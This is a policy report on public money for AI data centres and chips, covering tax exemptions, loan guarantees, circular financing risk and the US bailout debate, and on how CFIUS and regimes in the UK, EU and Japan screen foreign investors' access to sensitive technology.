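The remaining instruments use little cash. Getting power and permits often delays a data centre more than raising money does, so a government can attract one by offering a site with a grid connection and a quick planning decision. The US government leases energy and defence department land to AI developers. According to the Global Network Initiative, the developers must in return use an "appropriate share" of American-made semiconductors.

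The UK has designated five AI Growth Zones and gives each £5m to encourage local use of AI. The government credits the zones with £28.2bn of private investment, more than a thousand times the £25m it is giving them. That ratio overstates the scheme's return, because the £25m excludes some of the support and some of the investment would probably have come to Britain anyway. Zones in Scotland and north-east England also get discounts on electricity, which someone has to pay for. Faster grid connections are valuable too, and if capacity is limited, giving one site priority makes a factory or housing development wait longer.

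If a data centre never opens, the state can lease its land again, but a new power line is harder to reuse. The utility will try to recover the line's cost from its other customers unless the developer has paid a deposit or agreed to a minimum bill.

The same site can receive several forms of help, and no single budget shows the total. A British startup could sell shares to Sovereign AI and then spend public cloud credits at a Growth Zone data centre that receives discounted electricity. The managers of each scheme would count the startup as their own success. The EU's gigafactory tender includes a partial safeguard. If member states want to buy more computing time than the EU does, the extra spending must comply with the EU's state aid rules, which limit subsidies to companies.

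## What are the arguments for and against spending public money on it?

Every form of support moves some of a site's cost or risk from investors to taxpayers. That makes sense only if the site would not go ahead without help and the public gains something the owner cannot sell to its customers. Most disputes about public money for AI infrastructure are about whether one of those conditions is met.

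### What the public might gain

Supporters argue that computing power benefits people well beyond the company that owns it. Kristalina Georgieva (2026), head of the International Monetary Fund, estimates in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. That gain has yet to appear in the statistics. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Common Dreams' *IMF Warns of Debt-Fueled AI Spending*, notes that recent productivity growth has at best kept to its trend. Georgieva expects the gain to come as businesses and workers change how they work. They can do that with computing rented from another country, so her estimate is a better argument for helping people use AI than for hosting the machines.

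Researchers and small firms gain from a local site only if they can afford computing time on it. India's subsidised marketplace gives them affordable time directly, whereas a sales-tax exemption for a cloud company's campus does so only if the state requires the company to reserve computing time for them.

The national security argument is stronger. IFP, a Washington think tank, pointed out in early 2025 that AI companies are racing one another, so a company that spends enough to keep out state-backed hackers risks falling behind. If a hostile state steals a model, the whole country bears much of the harm. IFP proposed that the US government help finance power plants and speed up permits for very large sites, and require strong security in return. This argument justifies public support only if it comes with security conditions. A government could also require the same security by law and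 leave companies to pay for it.

IFP's cost figures suggest that help with getting an early grid connection is worth far more to a company than cheap electricity. IFP put the capital cost of a data centre at about $45,000 for each NVIDIA H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity cost about $560 a year, or 5% of the annual capital cost. A chip that stands idle for one month therefore wastes about $940, which is more than its power bill for a year.

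Governments also want protection against a foreign supplier's decisions. A country that rents its computing abroad can lose it when another government changes its rules. A domestic site reduces that risk, but most of its chips will be American and each replacement will need American consent, so public money buys protection for about as long as the installed chips stay useful. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, Eric Leandri, who runs the Abu Dhabi AI company Aleria, distinguishes control over AI systems from complete technological independence and says his company remains committed to NVIDIA.

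The last argument for support is that private lenders avoid the first projects to use a new technology. Investors demand a higher return on untested technology, such as small nuclear reactors or advanced geothermal plants, and IFP notes that energy projects often take longer to pay back than a data centre lasts. Later builders also learn from the first plant, but its investors cannot charge them for those lessons. This argument is strong for a new kind of power plant but weak for another hall of GPUs, because companies have already built many of them.

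### Private money and its price in late 2026

Opponents reply that private money is plentiful, and in the first half of 2026 it was. Morgan Stanley forecast nearly $570bn of AI-related borrowing worldwide for the year, according to International Finance's *AI-related debt issuance up for massive surge in 2026, says Morgan Stanley*. Companies had raised $236bn of that by 31 May, four times as much as in the same months of 2025. Georgieva notes that the largest cloud companies now account for 10% of new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe), up from less than 1% two years earlier. Technology companies have also moved more than $120bn of data-centre financing into separate companies funded by outside investors, according to a Financial Times analysis reported by EnterpriseAM.

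By November, weaker borrowers were paying far more. Daniel Horowitz, a conservative podcast host who opposes public support, cites a Reuters report on CoreWeave, a cloud company with about $50bn of debt. Insurance against its default cost about 13% of the insured sum each year (1,314 basis points), and some of its bonds yielded almost 18%. If lenders expect to recover 40% after a default, that price implies roughly a one-in-five chance of default every year. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers also charge for bearing the risk. Even so, a state that guaranteed such a borrower's debt for a single 2% fee would be charging for only a small part of what the cover is worth.

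The banks have also taken losses. HSBC sold about $300m of debt from Project Jupiter, an $18bn data-centre financing in New Mexico, for roughly 85 cents on the dollar, losing about $45m. The strongest companies, which least need a subsidy, still have plenty of private capital. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $9.1bn more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than its operations brought in, but its $265.1bn of cash and securities would last about seven years at that rate.

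Expensive credit justifies public support only if lenders have misjudged the risk, and the IMF's October 2026 analysis of circular financing gives them reasons for caution. In circular financing, a company invests in a customer that then commits to buying the investor's chips or cloud services. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports on the IMF's review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300bn of equity from investors and $650bn of debt, in exchange for $1.4tn of future revenue commitments. About $320bn of the debt relates to the companies that received the investment, and the investors guarantee some of it, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*.

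The IMF calls this danger "wrong-way risk", meaning that several losses happen together for the same reason. Suppose a chipmaker buys shares in an AI laboratory, guarantees its debts and relies on its orders. If the laboratory fails, the chipmaker loses the shares, has to pay the debts and loses the customer. NVIDIA's guarantee in Ohio is largely similar. NVIDIA earned $65.3bn in its latest quarter, so it could cover the whole $105bn with two quarters' profit. But the guarantee would most likely be called because AI demand had fallen, which would reduce those profits too.

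The IMF describes the investors in these deals as generally sound and does not predict a crash, though its review covers only deals that companies have disclosed. In April 2026 it still judged the effect on financial stability to be modest. In November IMF chief Georgieva put circular financing at just over $1tn, about two-thirds of it debt, according to UA.News' *IMF chief warns of $1 trillion in circular AI financing risks*. She said this was not yet too large for the financial system but was growing fast. In the fund's modelling, a reversal of AI investment would reduce global output by up to 0.4% by 2028.

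A government that guarantees AI loans takes on wrong-way risk, because borrowers would default just as its tax revenue fell. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that policymakers have much less room to support the economy after a shock than they once had. They recommend limits on AI borrowing, including tighter rules on how much banks lend to the sector, but a loan guarantee encourages banks to lend more.

Subsidies could also add to overbuilding. *The AI investment race*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI companies as rivals for a few dominant positions. In the model, each company commits too much too early, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. Because the model applies to companies racing for market share, it counts against subsidising their campuses more than against buying a computer for universities. However, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the same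 institution, consider the risks to financial stability moderate in *Financing the AI boom*, provided that AI companies meet high earnings expectations.

### Who keeps the gains

Critics say the state takes the losses and private owners take the profits. This is true of guarantees and most grants, but less true of public equity and the EU's purchase commitments. Governments can ask for a share of the profits, but investors may then refuse to invest, as they did at first with South Korea's national computing centre.

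Public loans for chips are riskier because chips lose value quickly. The IMF's *global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) warns that frequent upgrades will squeeze profits and require a lot of new debt. IFP assumes that a chip lasts four years, at which point the borrower would still owe 60% of a ten-year loan whose principal is repaid in equal parts. More recently, the Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that the fund sees growing evidence that AI may not require as much investment as companies have planned, which raises doubts about whether the chips will be needed.

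Outside the United States, much of a subsidy also leaves the country, because the largest cost of a site is chips and computing systems, which come mostly from American suppliers.

### What tax exemptions have bought

American states have the longest record of subsidising data centres. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in the state, counting builders and suppliers. If all of those jobs depended on the state's tax exemption for data centres, which cost $928m in 2023, the subsidy would have come to about $12,500 per job that year. But most of the work is in construction, and a typical finished building employs only about 50 people.

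The cost looks very different per permanent job. Twenty such buildings, each with 50 megawatts of computers, would total a gigawatt and employ 1,000 people. Virginia would give up $1.9bn to $2.5bn of sales tax on their first set of equipment, or about $2m per permanent job. In 2016 Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against wasteful business subsidies, found a similar average of $1.95m per job across 11 large data-centre deals.

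Virginia's auditors estimated that the state recovers 48 cents in tax for each dollar it gives up through its data centre tax exemption. Local governments do better because they can tax the equipment every year, and in one locality data centres supplied 31% of all revenue. In 2019 the auditors also concluded that, without the exemption, companies would have taken about 90% of their data centre investment elsewhere.

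That last figure is good news for Virginia but bad news for the country, because most of those data centres would presumably have gone to another state, so American taxpayers paid largely to change where they were built. The same happens when countries outbid each other for a site that would have been built somewhere anyway. The EU's state aid rules restrain this competition among its members, but no comparable rule binds American states or the rest of the world.

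### The dispute over a US bailout

A government can also support an industry without deciding to. If lenders believe the government would rescue a company from failure, they charge that company lower interest, and taxpayers carry the risk without being paid for it.

The American debate over public support for AI infrastructure began in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one leading AI company failed, others would take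 its place.

Altman's denial was accurate about guarantees, but OpenAI had also asked for another kind of public money. In October 2025 it urged the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. If the credit covered computing systems, it would be worth $12bn to $16bn per gigawatt at the prices NVIDIA expects in Ohio. The Ohio project eventually got its backstop from NVIDIA.

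A year later, critics on the left and the right described a bailout already under way. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) distinguishes overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, from covert ones, such as tax relief and looser rules. It classifies the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed in November 2026, as covert. Horowitz objects to the White House's role in restoring Jensen Huang as NVIDIA's chief executive after he resigned, and to President Trump's suggestion that the government might buy a stake in the company.

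The critics' most concrete complaint is that the bill may not protect electricity customers. Advocates say its "ratepayer protection" rules guarantee that developers will pay for the power lines and plants they need. But according to Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, the bill does not make developers pay upfront. Utilities need only obtain "reasonable financial assurances" from the data centre's owner or operator, which is often a shell company with few assets. The rules would therefore protect households if the assurance were a cash deposit or a guarantee from the parent company, but not if it were only a promise from the shell company.

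The wider charge is weaker, because faster permits and lighter regulation help healthy and failing companies alike and do not repay anyone's lenders. Investors also do not seem to expect a general rescue, since they would not pay 13% a year to insure CoreWeave's debt if they expected Washington to save the company. They may still expect help for a company as large as NVIDIA, and officials' statements in 2025 cannot bind a government that faces a crash later. Some federal money is already at risk through the Energy Department's loans to utilities.

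### Foreign money in place of a subsidy

Foreign capital seems to offer a way around these problems. IFP warned that Gulf states could draw American companies abroad by using sovereign wealth funds to pay the upfront costs. A host government can seek the same money for sites at home and keep its own budget for other things.

A subsidy can make an unprofitable project worth building, whereas an ordinary investor, foreign or domestic, funds only projects it already expects to be profitable. If the investor is foreign, the host country pays for the capital through the returns that go abroad. Foreign capital replaces a subsidy only when the investor accepts less than the market return. If private investors want 12% a year on a $10bn site and a state-owned investor accepts 8%, the state-owned investor gives up $400m a year. The host government should find out what that investor expects in exchange.

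Foreign investors may have harmless motives. A fund may want to spread its risks or, like Japan, to win orders for its own country's suppliers. Japan also got lower tariffs, so the United States is paying for the Japanese-funded gas plant partly in lost tariff revenue. Other investors may want reserved computing time, a board seat or places for their engineers. Accepting those demands saves public money but also widens access to the technology, and only the saving appears in a budget.

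The EU's gigafactories involve the same exchange, but with customers instead of shareholders. Foreign cloud companies that sign up as anchor customers reduce the public purchases a site needs. Open Future found that the tender lets these companies run their own services on the capacity they buy, and that those services may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions. Bidders must plan to reduce their dependence on a few large customers over time. Until that dependence falls, the EU saves money by giving up some control over who uses the chips.

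Foreign money saves public money when a project is sound but too large for local lenders. The host then needs no subsidy, and it can refuse rights that the investor does not need to protect its money. The host has less power to refuse when the project is weak, because the investor knows the public would otherwise have to pay.

### Taxing data centres built abroad

A government can also try to keep data centres at home by making foreign sites more expensive. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. The effects would depend on the rate, tax base and starting date, none of which The National's report gives.

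A tax of this kind would need no public money and might raise some. But companies often build abroad to be near their customers or to comply with laws that keep data in a country, which a site in the United States would not let them do. They could also avoid a tax on construction by renting. According to a European Commission assessment cited by Open Future, developers in Europe often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If the tax also covered leases, European developers could lose the customers whose contracts help them get bank loans, and their governments would have to offer larger subsidies or find other foreign tenants.

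Some Gulf companies would welcome the change. Ammar Alali, who runs the Saudi cooling company Strataphy, told The National that restrictions on American infrastructure providers would be "fantastic news" for the firm, though Alali does not expect them to go that far. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, sees a risk and an opportunity in unpredictable American policy.

The tax could also work against American security aims. An American company that operates a data centre abroad must obey American law and can be made to hand over its customer records. If the tax drove it out, a local company might take over, and US officials would find it harder to learn who was using the chips.

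## How does investment screening test a foreign investor's access?

A government that takes foreign money in place of its own has to find out what rights the investor gets in return. In the United States, CFIUS does this. It is a committee of nine departments and White House offices, chaired by the Treasury. It may consider only national security, and it can act only on deals that could give a foreign investor control of a US business or certain rights in a sensitive one, and on some purchases of land near sensitive government sites.

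### Control

CFIUS can review a deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business in any industry. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" at a company, whether or not the investor uses that power. The power can come from shares, board seats or a contract. Several of the ten matters listed in the definition concern access to technology, including signing or ending significant contracts, setting the rules for non-public technical information, and hiring or dismissing staff who work with sensitive technology. A data centre's main lease would be a significant contract, so an investor who can veto it has a say in who uses the chips.

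No percentage of shares settles the matter, as the regulation's own examples show.

| Foreign stake | Rights that come with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | A permanent agreement to stay passive, with two of those protections | No |
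| 49% of a fund | None, because a general partner decides everything | No |
| 49% of a fund | Can veto major investments and choose who sits on companies' boards for the fund | Yes |

The standard protections include the right to block a sale of all the company's assets and the right to buy new shares to avoid dilution. They protect the investor's money without giving the investor a say in how the business is run.

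The examples hold only if no other facts matter, and in practice CFIUS has interpreted control broadly. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Shifts Focus of Critical Technology Mandatory Notifications to Export Controls* reports cases in which the committee found that investors with 15% of the shares and one board seat had control. An investor with 13% and a board seat therefore could not safely rely on the table.

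Small foreign holdings can also add up to control. If a US investor owns half of a company and five unrelated foreign investors own 10% each, the foreign investors do not control it unless they vote as a bloc, whether by formal or informal arrangement. CFIUS also considers whether several investors belong to the same government, so it may treat two sovereign wealth funds from one state as a single larger holder.

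All of this applies only to investment in an existing US business. A foreign company that makes a greenfield investment, buying empty land and building a new data centre on it, acquires no such business. This is a large gap for AI infrastructure, since most big campuses are new. In February 2025, the White House promised in its *America First Investment Policy* (2025) to seek stronger CFIUS authority over greenfield projects, in consultation with Congress.

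### Smaller stakes in sensitive businesses

A rule for deals since February 2020 reaches investments that fall short of control. It applies to a "TID US business", short for technology, infrastructure and data, meaning one involved with critical technologies, certain critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. According to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, CFIUS can review a non-controlling investment in such a business if it gives the foreign investor any one of these:

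- access to material non-public technical information that the business holds;
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone for a seat;
- a part in substantive decisions about its critical technology, infrastructure or personal data, beyond voting its shares.

The size of a foreign investor's stake hardly matters. In an example from eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, CFIUS can review a 4% stake whose holder may send an observer to board meetings. Technical information has a fairly narrow meaning. For critical technology, it is information needed to design, make or test the technology. In an example from FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information*, a company agrees to tell a fund when it finishes a prototype but gives no technical details, so the fund has not gained access to such information.

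It is less clear that a data centre counts as a TID business. Critical technologies are mostly items under export control, and the filing rule for them applies to companies that design, make, test or develop them. That includes chip designers, but it may not include a landlord that houses other companies' chips or a cloud provider that buys them. Such a company would have to qualify through its infrastructure or its customers' data. The regulation's infrastructure list names data centres that share a site with an undersea cable's landing station, but an inland campus would not qualify that way. The list also covers large parts of the power grid, so a gas plant could qualify more easily than the data centre it supplies. A foreign investor's observer on the board of a company that only houses chips might therefore see whatever the directors see without CFIUS having any right to review the investment.

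The rule also exempts "excepted investors", who come from a short list of close allies, such as Canada and the UK, and meet conditions on their ownership and management. They can take an observer's seat without falling under the rule for non-controlling stakes, but CFIUS can still review them if they gain control. In this respect, the American test depends on the investor's country of origin rather than its access.

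### Passive holdings and funds

Control transactions exclude stakes of 10% or less that an investor holds "solely for the purpose of passive investment". Meeting the 10% limit, often called a safe harbour, is not enough on its own. Under *§ 800.243*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a passive investor must also have no rights that could amount to control, none of the access rights in the TID rule and no purpose beyond passive investment, and must do nothing inconsistent with being passive. An investor who buys 7% of a sensitive company on the stock market and does nothing more would qualify. Under the 2025 White House policy, passive investment from every country is welcome on nearly the same terms.

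Limited partners in funds have a rule of their own. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* keeps a foreign partner's indirect stake outside review, even if the partner sits on the fund's advisory committee, on these conditions:

1. A general partner who is not a foreign person manages the fund alone.
2. The committee cannot approve or block the fund's investments, or the general partner's decisions about the companies it owns.
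3. The foreign partner cannot control the fund in another way, for instance by dismissing the general partner on its own.
4. The partner gets no technical information through the committee and none of the other access rights in the companies the fund owns.

The committee may still waive a conflict of interest, except in extraordinary circumstances. If a fund buys 10% of a chip company and one foreign limited partner gets the company's technical information, CFIUS can review that partner's indirect stake as a separate investment, even if the fund as a whole has done nothing unusual.

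A partner who meets the conditions does not have to file anything with CFIUS. CFIUS therefore relies on the investor's own reading of the fund agreement unless a tip or press report leads it to look into the investment.

### When a state-owned investor has to file

Most filings are voluntary. Investors file because clearance gives them a "safe harbour", which means CFIUS will not reopen the deal later unless, for instance, someone misled it or broke a condition. Filing is compulsory in two situations.

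One rule requires an investor to file if it is acquiring a "substantial interest" in a TID business and a single foreign state has a substantial interest in the investor. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the thresholds at 25% of the votes in the US business and 49% of the votes in the investor. If a state holds 49% of a company that buys 25% of a chip designer, the company must file, even though the state's economic share of the designer is only about 12%. A wholly state-owned fund that buys 24% does not have to file under this rule, even if it gets a board seat.

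For a partnership directed by a general partner, only the state's share of the general partner counts towards the 49%. A government could therefore supply nearly all of a fund's money as a limited partner and stay below the threshold. Basing the rule on who makes the decisions is sensible, but it makes the size of an investment a poor guide to whether anyone has to file.

The other situation concerns critical technology. The investor must file if the US business makes or develops technology that it could not export to the investor without an official authorisation. A foreign owner of the investor can also trigger this rule. In one of the regulation's examples, a company from country F buys a US manufacturer whose technology needs no licence for F. The buyer must still file because a citizen of country G, for which the technology does need a licence, owns 25% of the buyer.

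Investors have to file at least 30 days before completing the deal. CFIUS can waive the rule for state-linked investors that have cooperated with CFIUS before and show that their government does not direct their investments, but it granted no waivers in 2025.

### Three offers to one chip company

Suppose an American company designs AI chips that need a licence to export to most countries, and a foreign state-owned fund offers it $1bn. The fund's home country is not on the list of exempt allies.

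If the fund takes 10% of the shares with no board rights, no technical reports and no say beyond its votes, CFIUS has no basis for review, even though the buyer is a foreign government and the target is highly sensitive. If the fund later gained an observer's seat, CFIUS could review that new right.

If the fund takes the same 10% with an observer's seat from the start, it does not control the company, because an observer cannot vote. But the company is a TID business and the seat is one of the listed rights, so CFIUS can review the deal. The state-ownership rule does not require a filing, because 10% is below 25%, but the critical-technology rule does if the chips need a licence for the fund's home country. If the company only housed chips, the observer's seat might not bring the deal under review.

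If the fund lends the $1bn instead, the loan alone is outside CFIUS's reach, even if the company pledges all its assets as security. Under the lending rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the outcome depends on the rights the contract gives the lender. A lender that can appoint one of fifteen directors and receive dividends has made a covered investment, and one that can appoint most of the board has taken control. CFIUS will also accept a filing when default becomes likely enough that the lender may end up owning the business. It does not count a takeover after default if the foreign bank lent as part of a group and could not act without the agreement of most of the American lenders.

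Loans are the easiest way to put a large amount of foreign money into AI infrastructure without a review. The lack of review is reasonable for ordinary banks, but a state-owned lender could learn a good deal from the construction reports that borrowers normally send, without holding any shareholder-like rights.

### The cases of 2025

A party can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. An investigation can add another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. A deal under foreign government control goes to investigation unless officials decide that it will not harm national security. If CFIUS cannot resolve its concerns, it can send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

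CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025: 207 notices and 140 declarations. Because some deals involved more than one filing, National Law Review puts the number of distinct deals at about 274. It subtracts 36 declarations that CFIUS asked the parties to refile as notices and 37 notices that parties withdrew and refiled within the year.

CFIUS cleared 92 of the declarations, or 66%, down from 78% in 2024. It investigated 114 of the notices. Parties withdrew 61 notices, refiled 51 of those and abandoned ten deals, seven because they could not agree with CFIUS on security conditions. Only 15 notices ended in a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions on the investor. The president blocked two deals.

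Rare refusals are not evidence of weak screening, because investors drop or restructure doubtful deals before they file. The figures also provide little information about access, because CFIUS must keep filings confidential and its report does not break cases down by the right that triggered review. A reader cannot tell how many cases involved a board observer seat and how many a full takeover.

Data centres barely appear in the figures for declarations. Companies in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting accounted for three of 365 declarations over the three years to 2025. Some data-centre deals will have been filed as notices or counted under other headings, such as real estate. Even so, the number is small for a period of record construction, and it is consistent with the gap in screening for new buildings and the doubt about whether a data centre counts as a TID business.

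The process also depends on annual funding from Congress. When funding lapsed in late 2025 and early 2026, the legal deadlines stopped for more than 120 days in total.

### The search for deals that nobody filed

CFIUS can review a deal without a filing, including one that closed years ago. Its staff look for such deals in commercial databases, press reports, tips from the public and classified reporting. In 2025 they identified thousands of candidates, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine cases. In two more, the parties filed on their own after officials contacted them.

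The drop from thousands to nine is hard to interpret. Most of the candidates probably needed no filing, because filing is usually voluntary and many foreign purchases have nothing to do with security. But officials looked closely at only 90, so nobody knows how many of the rest were troubling. This kind of search is also better at finding takeovers, which companies announce, than observer seats or information rights, which are set out in private contracts.

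When CFIUS finds a deal after it has closed, the investor can be forced to sell. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of display systems, without a review, and a presidential order later made it sell the company, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. A forced sale ends the investor's ownership, but its staff keep what they have already learned. CFIUS also made two formal findings in 2025 that parties had broken the mandatory filing rule.

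### Vetting the investor in advance

The America First Investment Policy calls for easing restrictions on foreign investors in sensitive sectors "in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence" from the predatory investment practices of China and other adversaries. It also lists Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro government in Venezuela as adversaries. The policy promises a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, provided they avoid partnerships with adversaries.

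An investor's distance from China does not determine how much access to American technology it seeks. An investor with no Chinese ties may still ask for a board seat and technical reports, and its own government may want the technology, while an investor with large Chinese holdings may ask only for dividends. The policy makes good sense if the main danger is that technology passes through a friendly investor to China, but it does less about a friendly state that wants the technology for itself.

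The Treasury's way of measuring distance is the Known Investor Program, which it announced in May 2025. It began with a voluntary pilot among some of the investors that file most often, who answered a longer questionnaire than a normal filing requires. Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) then proposed 15 eligibility criteria and invited comments. An investor would need at least three filings in the past three years and would have to expect another within 12 months. It would be ineligible if:

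- an adversary government, or a company on certain US sanctions and export-control lists, held more than 10% of it or could appoint a director;
- any of its directors or officers were nationals of an adversary country or mainly based there;
- more than half of its employees worked in adversary countries;
- it knowingly used equipment from companies on some of those lists.

The criteria vary in strictness. A fund with 45% of its staff in China would pass the employee test, while a fund with no office in China but one Chinese national among its officers would fail. The equipment rule could exclude an otherwise suitable investor over a few network parts. The filing requirement is easy to meet. Only one of the three earlier filings needs to have ended in clearance or in CFIUS telling the parties that it could not reach a conclusion from a declaration, so an investor could qualify without CFIUS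 ever having cleared one of its deals.

The questionnaire covers access in more detail than the criteria do. It covers everyone with more than 5% of the investor, the members of its funds' advisory committees, the vetoes it normally demands from American companies, and how its board representatives pass information about a company to colleagues. The answer about board representatives is useful because a board seat matters far more if the director's notes go to a ministry or to a rival company in the same portfolio. But the investor applies the criteria to itself and certifies its own answers, so they are evidence only to the extent that CFIUS checks them.

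*US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of the Known Investor Program, has described vetting the parties first and examining the terms of the deal afterwards. The Treasury expected to start the programme in early 2027, with no formal change to the legal timetable. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that members will still have to make any filing the law requires, and that membership guarantees no outcome. The likely benefit is avoiding the second stage, the investigation. In 2025, cases that closed in the first stage took about 45 days, while those that went to investigation took about 83. State-owned investors have the most to gain, since their takeovers go to investigation by default.

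Advance vetting can establish who owns an investor, who makes its decisions, where it does business and whether it has kept earlier promises to CFIUS. Those facts change slowly, so collecting them again for every deal adds little. Vetting cannot establish what a particular contract gives the investor. For example, a fund that has bought three passive stakes in property companies may next ask an AI laboratory for a board observer seat and places for two of its engineers, and its record would not help reviewers assess that request. Vetting also doesn't cover the other investors in the deal, the site's operator or its tenants. The facts go out of date when the fund gains a new partner, and in February 2026 the Treasury was still asking how often members should update their answers.

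The programme would be safest if officials used it to shorten their questions about the investor and spent the time saved examining the contract. The risk is that busy officials will assume a deal is safe because they know the investor.

### Screening in Britain, the EU and Japan

Other countries combine shareholding and access in different ways.

| Regime | What brings a deal under review | Part played by access |
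|---|---|---|
| United States | Control at any percentage, or listed rights in a sensitive business | Enough to bring a minority stake under review |
| United Kingdom | Crossing 25%, 50% or 75% of shares or votes in sensitive areas; officials can also call in other deals | Gaining the use of an asset can lead to a call-in |
| European Union | Investments that allow a part in management or control; national laws set the thresholds | A factor in judging the risk |
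| Japan | 1% of a listed company, or any share of an unlisted one, in designated sectors | Giving up access can exempt the investor from advance filing |

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 bases compulsory notification mainly on the size of an investor's shareholding. The regime began in January 2022 with 17 sensitive areas, including AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. An investor in a company in one of these areas must notify the government before its shares or votes cross a threshold, and any such deal completed without approval is void. The government can also call in a purchase that gives someone "material influence" over a company's policy, or the right to use or direct the use of an asset such as land, equipment or technical know-how.

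As worded, the asset power could cover a long lease of a data hall full of chips, even though no shares change hands. Notifying the government of such a deal is voluntary, however, so officials can act only if they hear of it. The Act applies to British as well as foreign buyers, and nationality is only one of the facts that officials weigh. This makes it closer to a separate access check than the American system is.

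In the EU, national authorities screen foreign investments. A 2019 EU regulation set up cooperation between them, and in December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a stricter replacement, which will apply after a transition period. Every member state will have to screen foreign investment in a common minimum list of sectors, which includes semiconductors and some kinds of AI. The new rules also cover EU-based investors controlled from outside the EU. Under the 2019 regulation, a foreign investment is one that creates lasting links with a company, including a part in its management or control. Authorities may then consider whether it would give access to sensitive information. A small stake with an observer's seat could therefore be reviewed in one country but not in another, depending on national law.

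Since 2020, Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act has required foreign investors to file before acquiring 1% of a listed company in a designated sector, down from 10%. An investor is exempt if neither it nor its close associates join the board, and if it does not propose selling the sensitive business or seek non-public information about the company's technology. Further conditions apply in the most sensitive sectors. Foreign state-owned investors generally cannot use the exemption, apart from sovereign wealth funds that the finance ministry has approved.

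The American and Japanese rules separate passive from active investors in much the same way, but their reporting requirements differ. A passive investor in an American company files nothing, while an exempt investor in Japan has to report its purchase afterwards. This gives the Japanese government a list of investors who promised to stay away from the technology, so it can check on them. The reports mean more paperwork for many harmless purchases, but they supply the evidence that CFIUS lacks when it searches for unfiled deals.

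### American money going abroad

The United States also screens American investment abroad, because investors can bring expertise and contacts to a foreign company along with their money. Since January 2025, Americans have had to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese semiconductor and AI companies and have been barred from making others. The programme received about 100 notifications in its first 21 months, according to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025, and in October 2026 the Treasury proposed new rules to carry out that law, with comments due by 7 December. *Treasury proposes new restrictions on foreign tech investments* (Hensley, 2026) reports that the rules would cover AI, supercomputing and other technologies in rival nations. They would affect an American cloud company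 or fund that wanted to finance a data centre with a Chinese partner, but would not require checks on who uses a data centre in the United States.

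## How is a foreign owner kept away from technology it has paid for?

A government that finds a risk in a foreign investment can still let the investor keep its shares and profits on the condition that it stays away from the technology. The United States does this through standing rules for foreign-owned companies that work on classified government contracts, and through mitigation agreements that CFIUS negotiates for individual deals.

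### Foreign owners of defence contractors

A US company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot handle classified information unless it has taken approved steps to contain the risk. eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines FOCI as a foreign party's power to decide a company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt a classified contract. The power can come from shares, a contract or a say in choosing directors, and it counts even if the foreign party has never used it.

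The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, applies these rules to defence contractors. Its remedies for foreign ownership require owners with more power over a contractor to give up more of that power.

| Remedy | Owner's position | What the owner keeps | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to choose a director | Shares and votes | Any access to classified information |
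| Security control agreement | A minority stake with a board seat | The seat and a voice in the business | Classified information, and any place on the security committee |
| Special security agreement | Control of the company | A minority of board seats and a voice in the business | Its board majority, as well as classified information |
| Proxy agreement | Control of the company | Profits, legal title and approval of a few major decisions | Its votes, board seats and role in management |
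| Voting trust | Control of the company | Profits and approval of the same decisions | All of that and legal title to the shares |

A board resolution places almost no burden on the owner. In the example in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a British investor holds 10% of the votes and cannot appoint a director. The company's board names the investor in the resolution and certifies every year that the investor does not need classified information and will not get it.

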